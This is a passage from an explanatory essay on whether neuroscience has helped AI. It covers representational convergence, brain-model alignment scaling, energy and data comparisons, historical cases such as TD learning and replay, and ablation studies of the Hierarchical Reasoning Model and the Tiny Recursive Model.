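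To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and calculated the scores that chance alone would produce. After the correction, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared. Networks still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours, though not on how close they are. Comparing neighbours was less open to the original problem because the overlap expected by chance doesn't depend on the size of the networks. If researchers compare each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,001 items, chance produces an overlap of 10/1,000, or 1 percent.

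*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that shared relations extend beyond close neighbours, but that convergence is weaker on measures that require closer agreement on distances. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites the correction by Gröger and colleagues as a warning that the alignment first reported for the Platonic hypothesis may partly reflect chance correlations. Even so, networks seem to learn some of the same relationships between things. This doesn't show that they use the same algorithm, since two people can agree that Lyon is nearer to Geneva than to Lille even if one used a map and the other a train timetable.

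### Do better networks become more like the visual cortex?

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) draws a prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains share the representation that networks are converging on, whatever drives that convergence should also make networks match brains better. Researchers have tested this kind of prediction most thoroughly in vision. They show the same pictures to animals and to a network, then use some of the pictures to fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the network's units. They test the formula on the remaining pictures.

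Shortly after AlexNet, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, note that a network trained only to classify objects matched neural responses better than one trained directly to predict them. A later study found that networks' accuracy on ImageNet photographs had a 0.92 correlation with how well they predicted IT responses, although the relationship was weaker among the best networks.

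The link between a network's accuracy and how well it predicts neural responses has since broken down. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys and found that more accurate networks tended to predict responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex less well. A small network with 74.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet predicted these responses as well as a much larger one with 84.9 percent. The recordings covered fewer than 100 neurons and only 14 pictures per monkey, but the decline also appeared in three other sets of IT data.

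Linsley, Feng and Serre studied a larger collection of networks and found the turning point at about 70 percent accuracy, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in neural responses. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. Linsley's group also ran a game in which people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object. As networks passed human accuracy, they relied less on those parts and more on backgrounds, textures and labels in the image. When the group trained networks to use the marked parts, the match with IT improved, so the networks' structure was probably not the main problem.

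Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, ran a more controlled test. They trained over 600 networks of different designs and sizes on different amounts of data, and then fitted curves to the results. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, the curves are:

match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

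C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The behavioural match measures whether a network confuses the same objects that primates do. Increasing the computation from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations raises the predicted neural match only from 0.42 to 0.45, with a limit of 0.48. The predicted behavioural match rises from 0.39 to 0.54 and approaches 1 with more computation. By this formula, a behavioural match of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than any training run to date.

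If these curves are right, networks can come to make the same mistakes as a monkey while remaining quite different inside. That would count against the idea that a hard task leaves only brain-like solutions. The newest study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), used eight datasets from monkeys and people, including brain scans and recordings from inside and outside the skull. The match levelled off in every kind of recording, but it did not clearly fall the way it had for Linsley's group, so the plateau is better established than the decline.

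Part of the plateau may come from the test itself. Gokce and colleagues improved the match most by using more brain data to fit the formula that links network to neurons, which doesn't change the network. Gokce and Schrimpf also found that certain convolutional networks matched the brain quite well before training, when their weights were still random, as we would expect from Brooks's warning about circular models. The improvement in vision transformers is better evidence of real convergence, because they have much less of the visual cortex's structure built in and started with a poor match, but reached a similar level after enough training.

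Cao and Yamins can explain the plateau by saying that ImageNet is the wrong task. Monkeys never had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and Cao and Yamins expect different tasks to produce different solutions. By their definition, reaching superhuman accuracy on ImageNet is a harder version of the monkey's task only if every network that does so could also do what the monkey does. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the principle difficult to test unless researchers specify the brain's task in advance.

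A strict biological test would be of little use whether or not hard tasks force networks to resemble the brain. If they do, nearly every working design would pass, but researchers could reach the same designs by training for performance. If they don't, the test would reject some designs that work. Biology could still save effort in the search. Gokce and colleagues found that CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system, matched the brain well after very little training, when transformers were far behind, although transformers could overtake it with more training. The comparison measured resemblance to the brain, not skill, so a network designed to resemble the brain had an early advantage.

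### How fair is the comparison with 20 watts?

The best argument for biological constraints, despite the success of unconstrained AI, is that brains do more with less energy. Fellous and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. At that rate, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, so the energy for one training run would power about 14,000 brains from birth to age 20.

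But engineers train a model once and then copy it. If 100 million people use the same model, each person's share of the training energy is half a kilowatt-hour, about what a brain uses in 25 hours. Including the failed and preliminary experiments before the final run would raise the model's total.

Running a trained model takes energy in addition to that used for training, and the comparison should count energy per task as well as power. Suppose a person takes an hour to write a page, and a model that draws 600 watts takes a minute. The person's brain uses 20 watt-hours and the model uses 10, although the model draws 30 times as much power. These figures are invented, but they show that a system can draw far more power and still use less energy per task. Power matters much more for a robot that has to carry its own power supply.

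Leo Kozachkov, then a researcher at IBM, told Quanta Magazine that the field has not agreed on whether hundreds of millions of years of evolution should count as part of the brain's training. Counting it would greatly increase the brain's energy total. A population of only 10,000 human brains, running for a million years at 20 watts each, would use about 1.75 million gigawatt-hours, enough for 35,000 training runs. But most of that energy went to staying alive rather than finding a better learning algorithm. And if evolution counts towards the brain's total, some of it should also count towards the language model's, because the model learns from text produced by evolved brains.

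The brain still has an advantage in hardware, and it proves that a machine can see, talk and control a body on 20 watts. Fellous and colleagues set a long-term goal of a computer that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt. Engineers could pursue that with circuits that, like the brain, have few units active at once, or by some other means. Low power is a reason to study the brain's methods, but a design that uses more power can still be intelligent.

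### Data and innate structure

A child who learns to recognise dogs from a few examples has already learned a lot about objects before hearing the word "dog". By the age of four, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of visual experience, or 63 million pictures at one a second. Many of these show the same few rooms, but the total is far more than the few million labelled pictures in ImageNet. Comparing the child's few examples of dogs with a language model's entire training data, which covers most of the internet, therefore mixes up two stages of learning. A fairer test would give a few pictures of an unfamiliar animal to a network that has already trained on many others.

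The difference in how much language people and models learn from is harder to dismiss. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 146 million words, while language models learn from trillions of tokens. The models also learn many more languages and subjects than any one person, which accounts for some of the gap. But a person becomes fluent in a first language after hearing less than a thousandth as many words.

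The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, writing with Fellous and colleagues, attributes much of this efficiency to innate structure. AI engineers usually start a network with random weights, whereas an animal starts with brain areas and patterns of connection that evolution shaped. These inductive biases include useful features, such as edge detectors in the visual cortex, that exist before the animal learns any particular task. Zador and colleagues propose replacing random weights with a compact set of developmental rules that grow a useful starting network.

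Counting evolution as earlier training therefore makes the child's few examples less surprising, but a genome can pass on only a limited amount of that training. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing even one bit for each would take more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. So the genome can supply rules for wiring a brain but not a finished set of weights. The child's brain has to get the remaining detail from development and experience, and it seems to do so with much less text than a language model needs.

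Engineers don't have to accept the genome's limit. They can copy every weight from an old model into a new one, and Sutton told Patel that this would be a huge saving, since every child has to learn about the world from scratch. Zador's proposal is also more compatible with the bitter lesson than it seems. Sutton objected to people writing their own discoveries into a system, whereas Fellous and colleagues suggest using an evolutionary or developmental search to find the rules. Researchers would then use biology to choose what kind of rules to search for, and performance to choose which ones to keep.

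### Learning after training

Most AI systems stop learning when their training ends. A doctor learns from every patient, but a program that reads medical scans can become less accurate when a hospital with different scanners starts using it, and it can't correct itself. Engineers partly compensate by letting models look up documents or draw on millions of tokens of recent text. Fellous and colleagues regard these as workarounds because the model's weights stay the same.

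Training a network on new examples can damage what it has already learned. Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. It has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 1 and 1. It is then trained only to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is zero, backpropagation changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The unit now gets the new case right but outputs 4 for the old one. Training on a mixture of old and new cases avoids this by finding weights of 3 and −1, which handle both.

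Brains may solve this problem with two memory systems. In the theory Fellous and colleagues describe, the hippocampus quickly stores individual events and replays them during sleep, so that the neocortex can slowly combine new memories with old ones. AI researchers already use replay in game-playing programs. The draft's goals for the next five years include adding several memory systems that work at different speeds and developing better tests of continual learning. In 2025 a team led by Srikanth Ramaswamy proposed giving networks signals like those of neuromodulators to help them learn continually, as Quanta Magazine reported.

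Comparing a brain that keeps learning with a frozen model is partly comparing an individual with a product. A company can collect data from all its cars, retrain their software and send the improvement to every car at once, which no animal can do. Language models can also use new information within a conversation. Patel suggested that this ability might extend to longer periods, and that language models could be the starting point for systems that learn on the job. Sutton thought that learning on the job has to change the weights, because the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything beforehand, including the habits of the people it will work with.

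Periodic retraining works well when many copies of a model face the same problems and can wait for the next version. It is much less useful for a household robot that has to learn where one family keeps its knives, or for an assistant whose employer changes a procedure that nobody else uses. The brain's way of learning has the clearest advantage in these cases, though engineers would still have to find out which parts of it they need.

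## Has neuroscience ruled ideas out, supplied them, or explained them afterwards?

AI researchers have borrowed from neuroscience for decades, so the history of AI gives some evidence of whether facts about the brain help the search for algorithms. Such a fact can play four roles:

- It can supply an idea that engineers didn't have, which adds a candidate to their list.
- It can confirm an idea that engineers have but haven't yet made to work well, which gives them a reason to keep trying.
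- It can eliminate an idea, so that engineers never build it.
- It can explain a method after it has succeeded, by showing that the brain does something similar. Neuroscientists may learn a lot from this, but engineers would have used the method anyway.

In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues claimed that neuroscience supplies ideas and confirms them, but not that it rules them out, which is the only one of the four roles that narrows the search. They also defined neuroscience broadly enough to include psychology. That matters because one of their main examples came from watching how animals behave, which doesn't require knowing anything about neurons.

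### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

In the early 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted to explain how animals learn and to build machines that learn. One puzzle was second-order conditioning. Once an animal has learned that a light means food, it can learn to respond to a bell that comes before the light, even if no food arrives during the bell training. An animal that learned only from food couldn't do this.

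Temporal-difference learning explains the effect by treating a rise in the prediction of reward much like a reward. In its simplest form:

prediction error = reward + new prediction − old prediction

Suppose food is worth 1, and the animal predicts 1 when it sees the light and 0 when it hears the bell. When the light follows the bell, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the earlier prediction changes by half of each error, the bell's prediction rises to 0.5, although no food has arrived. If the food never returns, the light's prediction falls, and eventually the bell's does too.

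In the 1990s neuroscientists recognised the same quantity in the firing of dopamine neurons. Wolfram Schultz had recorded these neurons in monkeys that received fruit juice after a signal. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed how well the recordings fitted the formula:

| Event | Prediction error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives unexpectedly | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst of firing |
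| Signal appears, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst of firing |
| Juice arrives as predicted | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Little change |
| Predicted juice does not arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Firing drops |

Sutton had published the algorithm in 1988, and Gerald Tesauro had already used it to build an expert-level backgammon program, so it did not come from research on the neurons.

The contribution of the animal experiments is harder to judge. Hassabis and colleagues call the development of temporal-difference methods "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* emphasises reinforcement learning's roots in control theory and dynamic programming, and describes the link to dopamine as a later convergence.

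The dates suggest that conditioning experiments gave Sutton and Barto a good problem to work on, but not the solution. They published models of conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same data, but only the later one used temporal-difference learning. In between, they had worked out the general problem of learning from delayed rewards. The engineer Arthur Samuel had come close to the idea much earlier. In 1959 he described a draughts program that adjusted its evaluation of a position to match its evaluation of later ones, and he did not base it on animal learning.

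The dopamine result had more influence as confirmation. Legg cited it in 2009 as a hint in favour of reinforcement learning, the approach for which DeepMind later became known. But the result fitted three variants of temporal-difference learning, so it strengthened the case for that family of algorithms without ruling out any of the three.

### Replay and the hippocampus

As a rat runs through a maze, neurons called place cells fire in an order that depends on its path. When the rat later rests, the cells fire in the same order again. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, report that rats do worse on a task after experimenters interfere with this replay, so the replay seems to help them learn.

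DeepMind used a form of replay in its deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. A program that learns from each frame as it arrives trains on thousands of nearly identical frames in a row, which can damage what it learned earlier. DQN instead stored its most recent million frames and repeatedly trained on small random samples of them. This mixed old situations with new ones and let the program learn from the same experience more than once.

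Hassabis and colleagues say that theories in which the hippocampus replays events to the slower-learning neocortex "directly inspired" this method. James McClelland and colleagues published the best-known of these theories in 1995. A year earlier, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton had reported that place cells that were active together in a maze were active together again during sleep.

But engineers already had the method. Long-Ji Lin, at Carnegie Mellon University, described experience replay for reinforcement learning in 1992, as a way to learn more from experiences that were hard to collect. DeepMind credited Lin's work in its first paper on DQN, in 2013. In the 2015 version, it called replay "biologically inspired" and cited both Lin and the neuroscientists.

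Replay is a better example of neuroscience confirming an idea than supplying one. Engineers had the method in 1992, neuroscientists found strong evidence of something similar in the brain over the next few years, and the method's most famous success came two decades later. The evidence from the brain gave a company run partly by neuroscientists a reason to take replay seriously, although the method's engineering advantages might have been enough.

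The two kinds of replay also differ in that the rat's place cells preserve the order of events, while DQN deliberately scrambled it. An engineer who had treated the order as a strict biological constraint would have lost one of the main benefits of DQN's replay, because random sampling breaks up runs of similar frames.

The same theory of the hippocampus inspired another game-playing method, episodic control, in 2016. For each action, the program keeps a list of past situations and the best total reward that followed each one. In a new situation, it finds the most similar entries on each list, averages their rewards and picks the action with the highest average. It can therefore repeat a success after seeing it once, without relying on slow changes to a network's weights. This looks more like an idea that neuroscience supplied, although comparing a new case with its nearest neighbours was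 already a standard method in statistics.

### Distributional reinforcement learning

An ordinary temporal-difference program learns the average reward to expect. If an action earns 1 or 9 points with equal probability, the program learns to expect 5, just as it would for an action that always earns 5. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind published a method that learns the whole distribution of possible rewards. Their program learned a probability for each of 51 values spanning the range of possible totals. It beat DQN on Atari games even though it still chose the action with the highest average reward.

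A population of simple predictors can also learn a distribution if some react more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. Each predictor settles where its upward and downward corrections balance. With rewards of 1 and 9, a predictor that settles at V satisfies:

up rate × (9 − V) = down rate × (V − 1)

If the two rates are equal, V is 5. If the up rate is three times the down rate, V is 7, and if the down rate is three times the up rate, V is 3. If an action always earned 5, all three predictors would settle at 5. The spread between optimistic and pessimistic predictors therefore shows how uncertain the reward is.

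This gave neuroscientists something new to look for. A reward of 4 is higher than the predictor at 3 predicted and lower than the ones at 5 and 7 predicted. If all dopamine neurons used the same average, they should all switch from firing less than usual to firing more than usual at about the same reward size.

Dabney and colleagues tested this in 2020 with recordings from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, where mice had received drops of liquid in seven sizes, chosen at random. The neurons switched at different sizes, and those that responded more strongly to good surprises tended to switch at larger rewards. Random differences between neurons could explain the varied switching points but would not easily explain this tendency. The team also reconstructed the approximate distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity.

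Here the influence clearly ran from AI to neuroscience. The method had improved game-playing programs three years before anyone reported the mouse result, so the data served more to explain a method that already worked than to confirm a doubtful idea. Some of the same people worked on both papers, so the two fields did not reach the idea independently. The mouse data are no less reliable for that, since the neurons might not have matched the prediction.

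The mouse result suggests that dopamine neurons don't all learn a single average, although the standard theory had assumed they did. If AI methods had to match the brain, this finding would have ruled out those that learn a single average. Engineers kept using those methods because they were simpler and often worked well enough.

### Has neuroscience eliminated anything?

In a clear case of neuroscience ruling out an idea, engineers would have taken a design seriously, dropped it because of a fact about the brain, and been right that it would have failed. Marr and Poggio's 1976 method isn't such a case, because the evidence against it concerned only human vision.

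In the history that Hassabis and colleagues tell, symbolic AI is the best candidate for an idea that neuroscience ruled out. In the early 1980s, most AI researchers were building systems that applied logical rules one step at a time, partly because they thought human intelligence worked by manipulating symbols. Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in the parallel distributed processing movement worked on neural networks instead, because what they knew about the brain suggested that many simple units work at once, with some randomness. They were among the first to appreciate what backpropagation could do.

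These researchers took facts about the brain as evidence against symbolic systems, and their choice of neural networks was a very good one. They also had an engineering reason, since symbolic systems seemed too brittle for messy real-world problems. The field as a whole did not follow them until networks performed better, decades later. Some symbolic methods also succeeded. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined neural networks with a tree search that works through possible moves and replies, a method with roots in classical AI. Researchers who had ruled out everything unlike a neural circuit would have ruled out that search.

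Computer vision has a smaller example of the same kind. Until the mid-2010s, most convolutional networks processed every part of an image with equal priority, while people and monkeys move their attention from place to place. DeepMind built a network that took a series of "glimpses", using earlier glimpses to choose the next one. It could ignore irrelevant objects, and the computation it needed grew more slowly with image size. The fact about the brain added a useful design, but convolutional networks that process the whole image stayed in use.

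Even if neuroscience often ruled out bad ideas, its successes would be hard to see. A researcher who drops an idea after reading about the brain usually has nothing to publish, and nobody builds the design to check that it would have failed. When neuroscience supplies an idea that works, there is a program to show for it. The lack of famous eliminations is therefore only weak evidence that they don't happen, but it also leaves supporters of using biology to narrow the search without a record of success to cite.

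### Explaining methods that already work

Neuroscientists have taken many of their theories from engineering and physics. They used information theory to explain why sensory neurons encode signals efficiently, and statistical mechanics to model memory. They also borrowed the Kalman filter, an algorithm that Rudolf Kálmán proposed in 1960 to keep a running estimate from noisy measurements. *The promise of NeuroAI* recounts that NASA engineers were then working on how to navigate a spacecraft around the Moon. Neuroscientists later used the filter to model how the brain tracks a moving arm.

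Large language models have increased this flow of ideas from AI to neuroscience. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) urges neuroscientists to investigate which principles of generative AI also operate in the brain. The candidates include attention, chain-of-thought generation, and quantization, which stores a network's numbers with less precision. AI products already use these principles, so finding any of them in the brain would come too late to help engineers discover them.

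Such discoveries can also be less impressive than they look. Researchers have reported that artificial networks trained to navigate develop units like grid cells, but a team at MIT analysed more than 11,000 of these networks and found that very few did so without special settings. According to Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain*, the settings that worked had no counterpart in biology. Researchers had in effect built in the resemblance they reported. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* (Arbib, 2025) similarly warns that success in fitting networks to ever larger sets of brain data must not distract researchers from finding out how the brain works.

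### What citations show

Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra took a more systematic approach in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), using citations to trace what each field takes from the other. Duarte concluded that the link is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly gets tools from AI, and much of what AI gets from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte writes that AI's recent achievements "owe neuroscience surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

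Neuroscientists' use of AI tools can make neuroscience and AI look more closely connected than they are. For example, neuroscientists use a program called DeepLabCut to track animals' movements automatically. The Transmitter points out that this is no different in kind from using AI to study protein folding, so people often don't count it as NeuroAI. A neuroscientist who cites DeepLabCut has benefited from AI, but the citation isn't evidence that either field has learned anything about how intelligence works.

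The neuroscience concepts that AI researchers use tend to be classical ones, which is more damaging to the case for pruning. If researchers mainly use ideas that are decades old, the detailed facts neuroscientists have collected since then have had little effect on which algorithms engineers try. But ideas may take decades to reach AI, as replay did to some extent, in which case today's neuroscience may matter later.

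Two commentaries in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* collection defend neuroscience's influence. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate it. Engineers who learn an idea from a colleague or a textbook may never cite the experiment behind it. The commentary suggests a less quantitative alternative, following the people who carried ideas between the fields. Hebb, McCulloch and Hinton, among others, started out wanting to understand the brain, and psychology and neurophysiology departments did much of the important work on neural networks in the late 20th century.

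But tracing neuroscience's influence through people can overestimate it, because neuroscientists also have ideas that don't come from neuroscience. Kim Stachenfeld, who works at Google DeepMind and Columbia University, said that DeepMind's neuroscientists were "bilingual" and published in both fields (Middlebrooks, 2024, *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence*). Their training gave them different ways of thinking about problems, but a lot of their best work, including networks that simulate physical systems, had very little to do with the brain.

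The other commentary argues that the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers shows substantial influence, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. This growth is compatible with Duarte's description of a narrow link. If, to use invented figures, neuro-inspired papers rose from 100 out of 1,000 to 1,000 out of 50,000, their number would grow tenfold while their share fell from 10 percent to 2. The absolute number is a better guide to how many ideas neuroscience has offered, and the share to how much AI depends on them. Parallels between AI tools and the brain are weaker evidence than either, because engineers may have arrived at the same design for reasons unrelated to the brain.

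A citation can also be a poor guide to how much neuroscience influenced a design. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC, which set out the basic design of modern computers, cited only one work, the paper by McCulloch and Pitts on nerve cells as logic devices. It also spent a chapter on whether the machine was sufficiently brain-like. Yet the report led to computers that separate memory from processing, a separation that designers of neuromorphic chips now want to undo.

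### How the fields grew apart

The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost 20 years at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and also has a post at Stanford. It describes neuroscience and AI as fields that share historical roots but have diverged. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still reveal something useful to AI in the long term.

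Hassabis and colleagues had noticed the separation between neuroscience and AI by 2017, and blamed the growing complexity of both subjects and firmer boundaries between disciplines. Stachenfeld attributes what happened next mostly to incentives. Researchers had shown that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and that some abilities appear only in larger models. A company with money could therefore count on a bigger model being better, whereas an idea from neuroscience might lead nowhere. By 2024 DeepMind's neuroscientists had largely moved on to other work.

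Companies stopped looking to neuroscience for ideas when they found a more reliable investment, so few people have tried its newer ideas at scale. The recent decline in its influence therefore doesn't show whether its ideas work, but it is a fair test of the claim that AI could not progress without them.

### When would engineers have found it anyway?

The influence of neuroscience on AI is the difference between how AI developed and how it would have developed without neuroscience. Nobody can observe the second, so researchers who agree on the history can still disagree about how much neuroscience influenced it. The case for NeuroAI that Zador and colleagues circulated in 2022 set off a public argument among AI researchers and neuroscientists. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, they disagreed about how much AI had taken from neuroscience and how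 much it should take in the future.

Even the people involved can give different accounts of where an idea came from. Hassabis and colleagues attribute dropout, a method that switches off a random selection of units for each training example, to the randomness of real neurons. But when Hinton's team described dropout in detail in 2014, they compared it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work well only in combination. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* links the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory that it can read from and write to, to the hippocampus, while Hassabis and colleagues compare it to models of working memory, which usually involve the prefrontal cortex.

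Independent inventions give the best evidence of what engineers would have found without biology. Lin described experience replay before Wilson and McNaughton published their recordings, so the recordings can't have helped engineers find the idea sooner, though they may have encouraged DeepMind to use it. Samuel's draughts program suggests that engineers could have reached temporal-difference learning without studying animals, but almost 30 years passed between that program and Sutton's general algorithm. Sutton's interest in conditioning may have brought the algorithm forward by some years, or not at all. There is no such comparison for convolutional networks, because Fukushima had read Hubel and Wiesel.

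How much time a hint from the brain can save also depends on how many others are searching. In the 1980s few people worked on neural networks, and an idea that one group missed could stay undiscovered for years. By 2026 far more researchers are searching, and AI agents can run thousands of experiments in a month. If small changes to existing systems could lead to an idea, someone will probably find it soon, even without neuroscience.

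## What happens when biological constraints are built into an AI system?

Researchers can test a biological feature by building the same system with and without it and comparing the results. Many published studies instead compare a complete brain-inspired system with a complete conventional one, and the two usually differ in several ways. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, is a good case because other teams analyzed its components within months.

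### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on three ideas from neuroscience. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas. Brain rhythms run at different speeds, for example theta at 4 to 8 cycles a second and gamma at 30 to 100. Feedback connections let the brain refine an answer repeatedly.

HRM therefore has a fast module and a slow one. Each is a small transformer with four layers, and each keeps a state, which is a list of numbers for every square of the puzzle. In the experiments, the model worked like this:

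1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and both states.
2. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result.
3. The model repeats steps 1 and 2, then reads an answer from the slow state.
4. It starts again from the states it has reached, for up to 16 passes in total.

Training corrects the model after every pass. Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as planning and the fast one as handling details, but say neither corresponds to a particular brain rhythm.

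Wang and colleagues also changed how the network learns. The usual way to train a looping network is to store every intermediate state and run backpropagation through all of them. They considered this biologically implausible, so they sent corrections only through the last update of each module. The mathematical justification for this shortcut requires the states to have reached a fixed point, where another update would change nothing. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 1" has a fixed point at 2. Starting from 0, it gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, so it takes several steps to get close.

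HRM has 27 million adjustable values, or parameters, and learned each type of puzzle from about 1,000 examples without first training on text. The main test was ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and gets two attempts. HRM scored 40.3 percent on the first version, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model.

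A transformer of the same size scored 21 percent, but it answered in a single pass, while HRM could refine its answer over 16 passes. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether HRM's advantage came from its two-speed hierarchy or from the repetition.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

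participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

If activity varies equally in three directions, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is 144/102, or about 1.4. After training, HRM's slow module had a ratio of about 90, three times the fast module's ratio of about 30. In mice, the ratio is about 2.25 times as high in higher areas of the cortex as in lower ones. An untrained copy of HRM had ratios of 41 and 42, so the difference between the modules came from training. That doesn't show that the two speeds caused it, because the slow module is also the only one that produces the answer. Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational.

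### Which parts of HRM mattered?

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published its own tests of HRM in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 percent on 100 hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize calls impressive for such a small model, and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the repeated passes.

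The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. With only one pass, the two performed equally well. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of its remaining lead.

The repeated passes mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from training, because a model that had trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on its first pass than a model that had trained with one. In Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, the main figures from this analysis are:

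| Model | Trained with one pass | Trained with repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 19% | 39% |
| Transformer of the same size | about the same as HRM | 35.7% |

Repetition therefore added about 20 points and the hierarchy about 3. Repeated refinement is one of the three ideas that Wang and colleagues took from the brain, so the result gives the biological approach some support. But engineers already had the idea. ARC Prize points out that the earlier Universal Transformer also combines a refinement loop with a way of deciding when to stop.

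ARC Prize also found that HRM learned little that carried over between puzzles. The original model trained on 960 tasks, including the worked examples (but not the answers) from the 400 it would face in the test. A version trained only on the examples from those 400 still scored 31 percent, compared with 41 percent for the full set. HRM identifies each puzzle by a code it learned in training, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it has never seen. Its win over o3-mini-high therefore compares a model specialized for the test puzzles with a general-purpose language model that can attempt new ones.

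*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) tested the hierarchy another way, by removing the slow module and doubling the fast one to eight layers. The new model performed as well as the original or slightly better, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Ge, Liao and Poggio all worked at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, so they had no obvious reason to be hostile to ideas from neuroscience.

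### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, thought HRM's biological arguments made it hard to tell which parts helped and why. Her replacement, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), keeps two states but drops the neuroscience. One state holds the current answer, and the other holds working notes. A single two-layer network updates the notes six times, then uses them to update the answer.

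TRM is much smaller than HRM and did better on all four sets of puzzles:

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 5 million (Sudoku) or 7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

It later won the top paper award in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, although a purpose-built system based on the language model Grok 4 had already scored higher on these puzzles, reaching 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

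Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed one part of TRM at a time and retrained it on Sudoku:

| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |

The largest drop, 31 points, came from restoring the shortcut that Wang and colleagues had defended as more biologically plausible. TRM instead runs backpropagation through a whole round of updates, which looks less like what a brain could do but works much better.

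The shortcut probably failed because it assumes that HRM's states have settled at a fixed point after only four updates. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, confirmed that this assumption often fails. They found that a puzzle can have several fixed points, some of them wrong answers, and that HRM tends to stay at the first one it reaches.

But TRM kept some of what HRM took from the brain. It still updates one state more often than the other, and it did worse with only one state. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that this is because a model with one state has to store its answer and its intermediate reasoning in the same place. If so, HRM's two speeds were useful, but for a reason unrelated to the cortex.

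### One state, many speeds

Later work has mostly cast doubt on the value of HRM's hierarchy. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) suggests that HRM's gains come largely from recurrence, the repeated use of the same network. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with recurrent transformers that have only one state, and one of them solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM.

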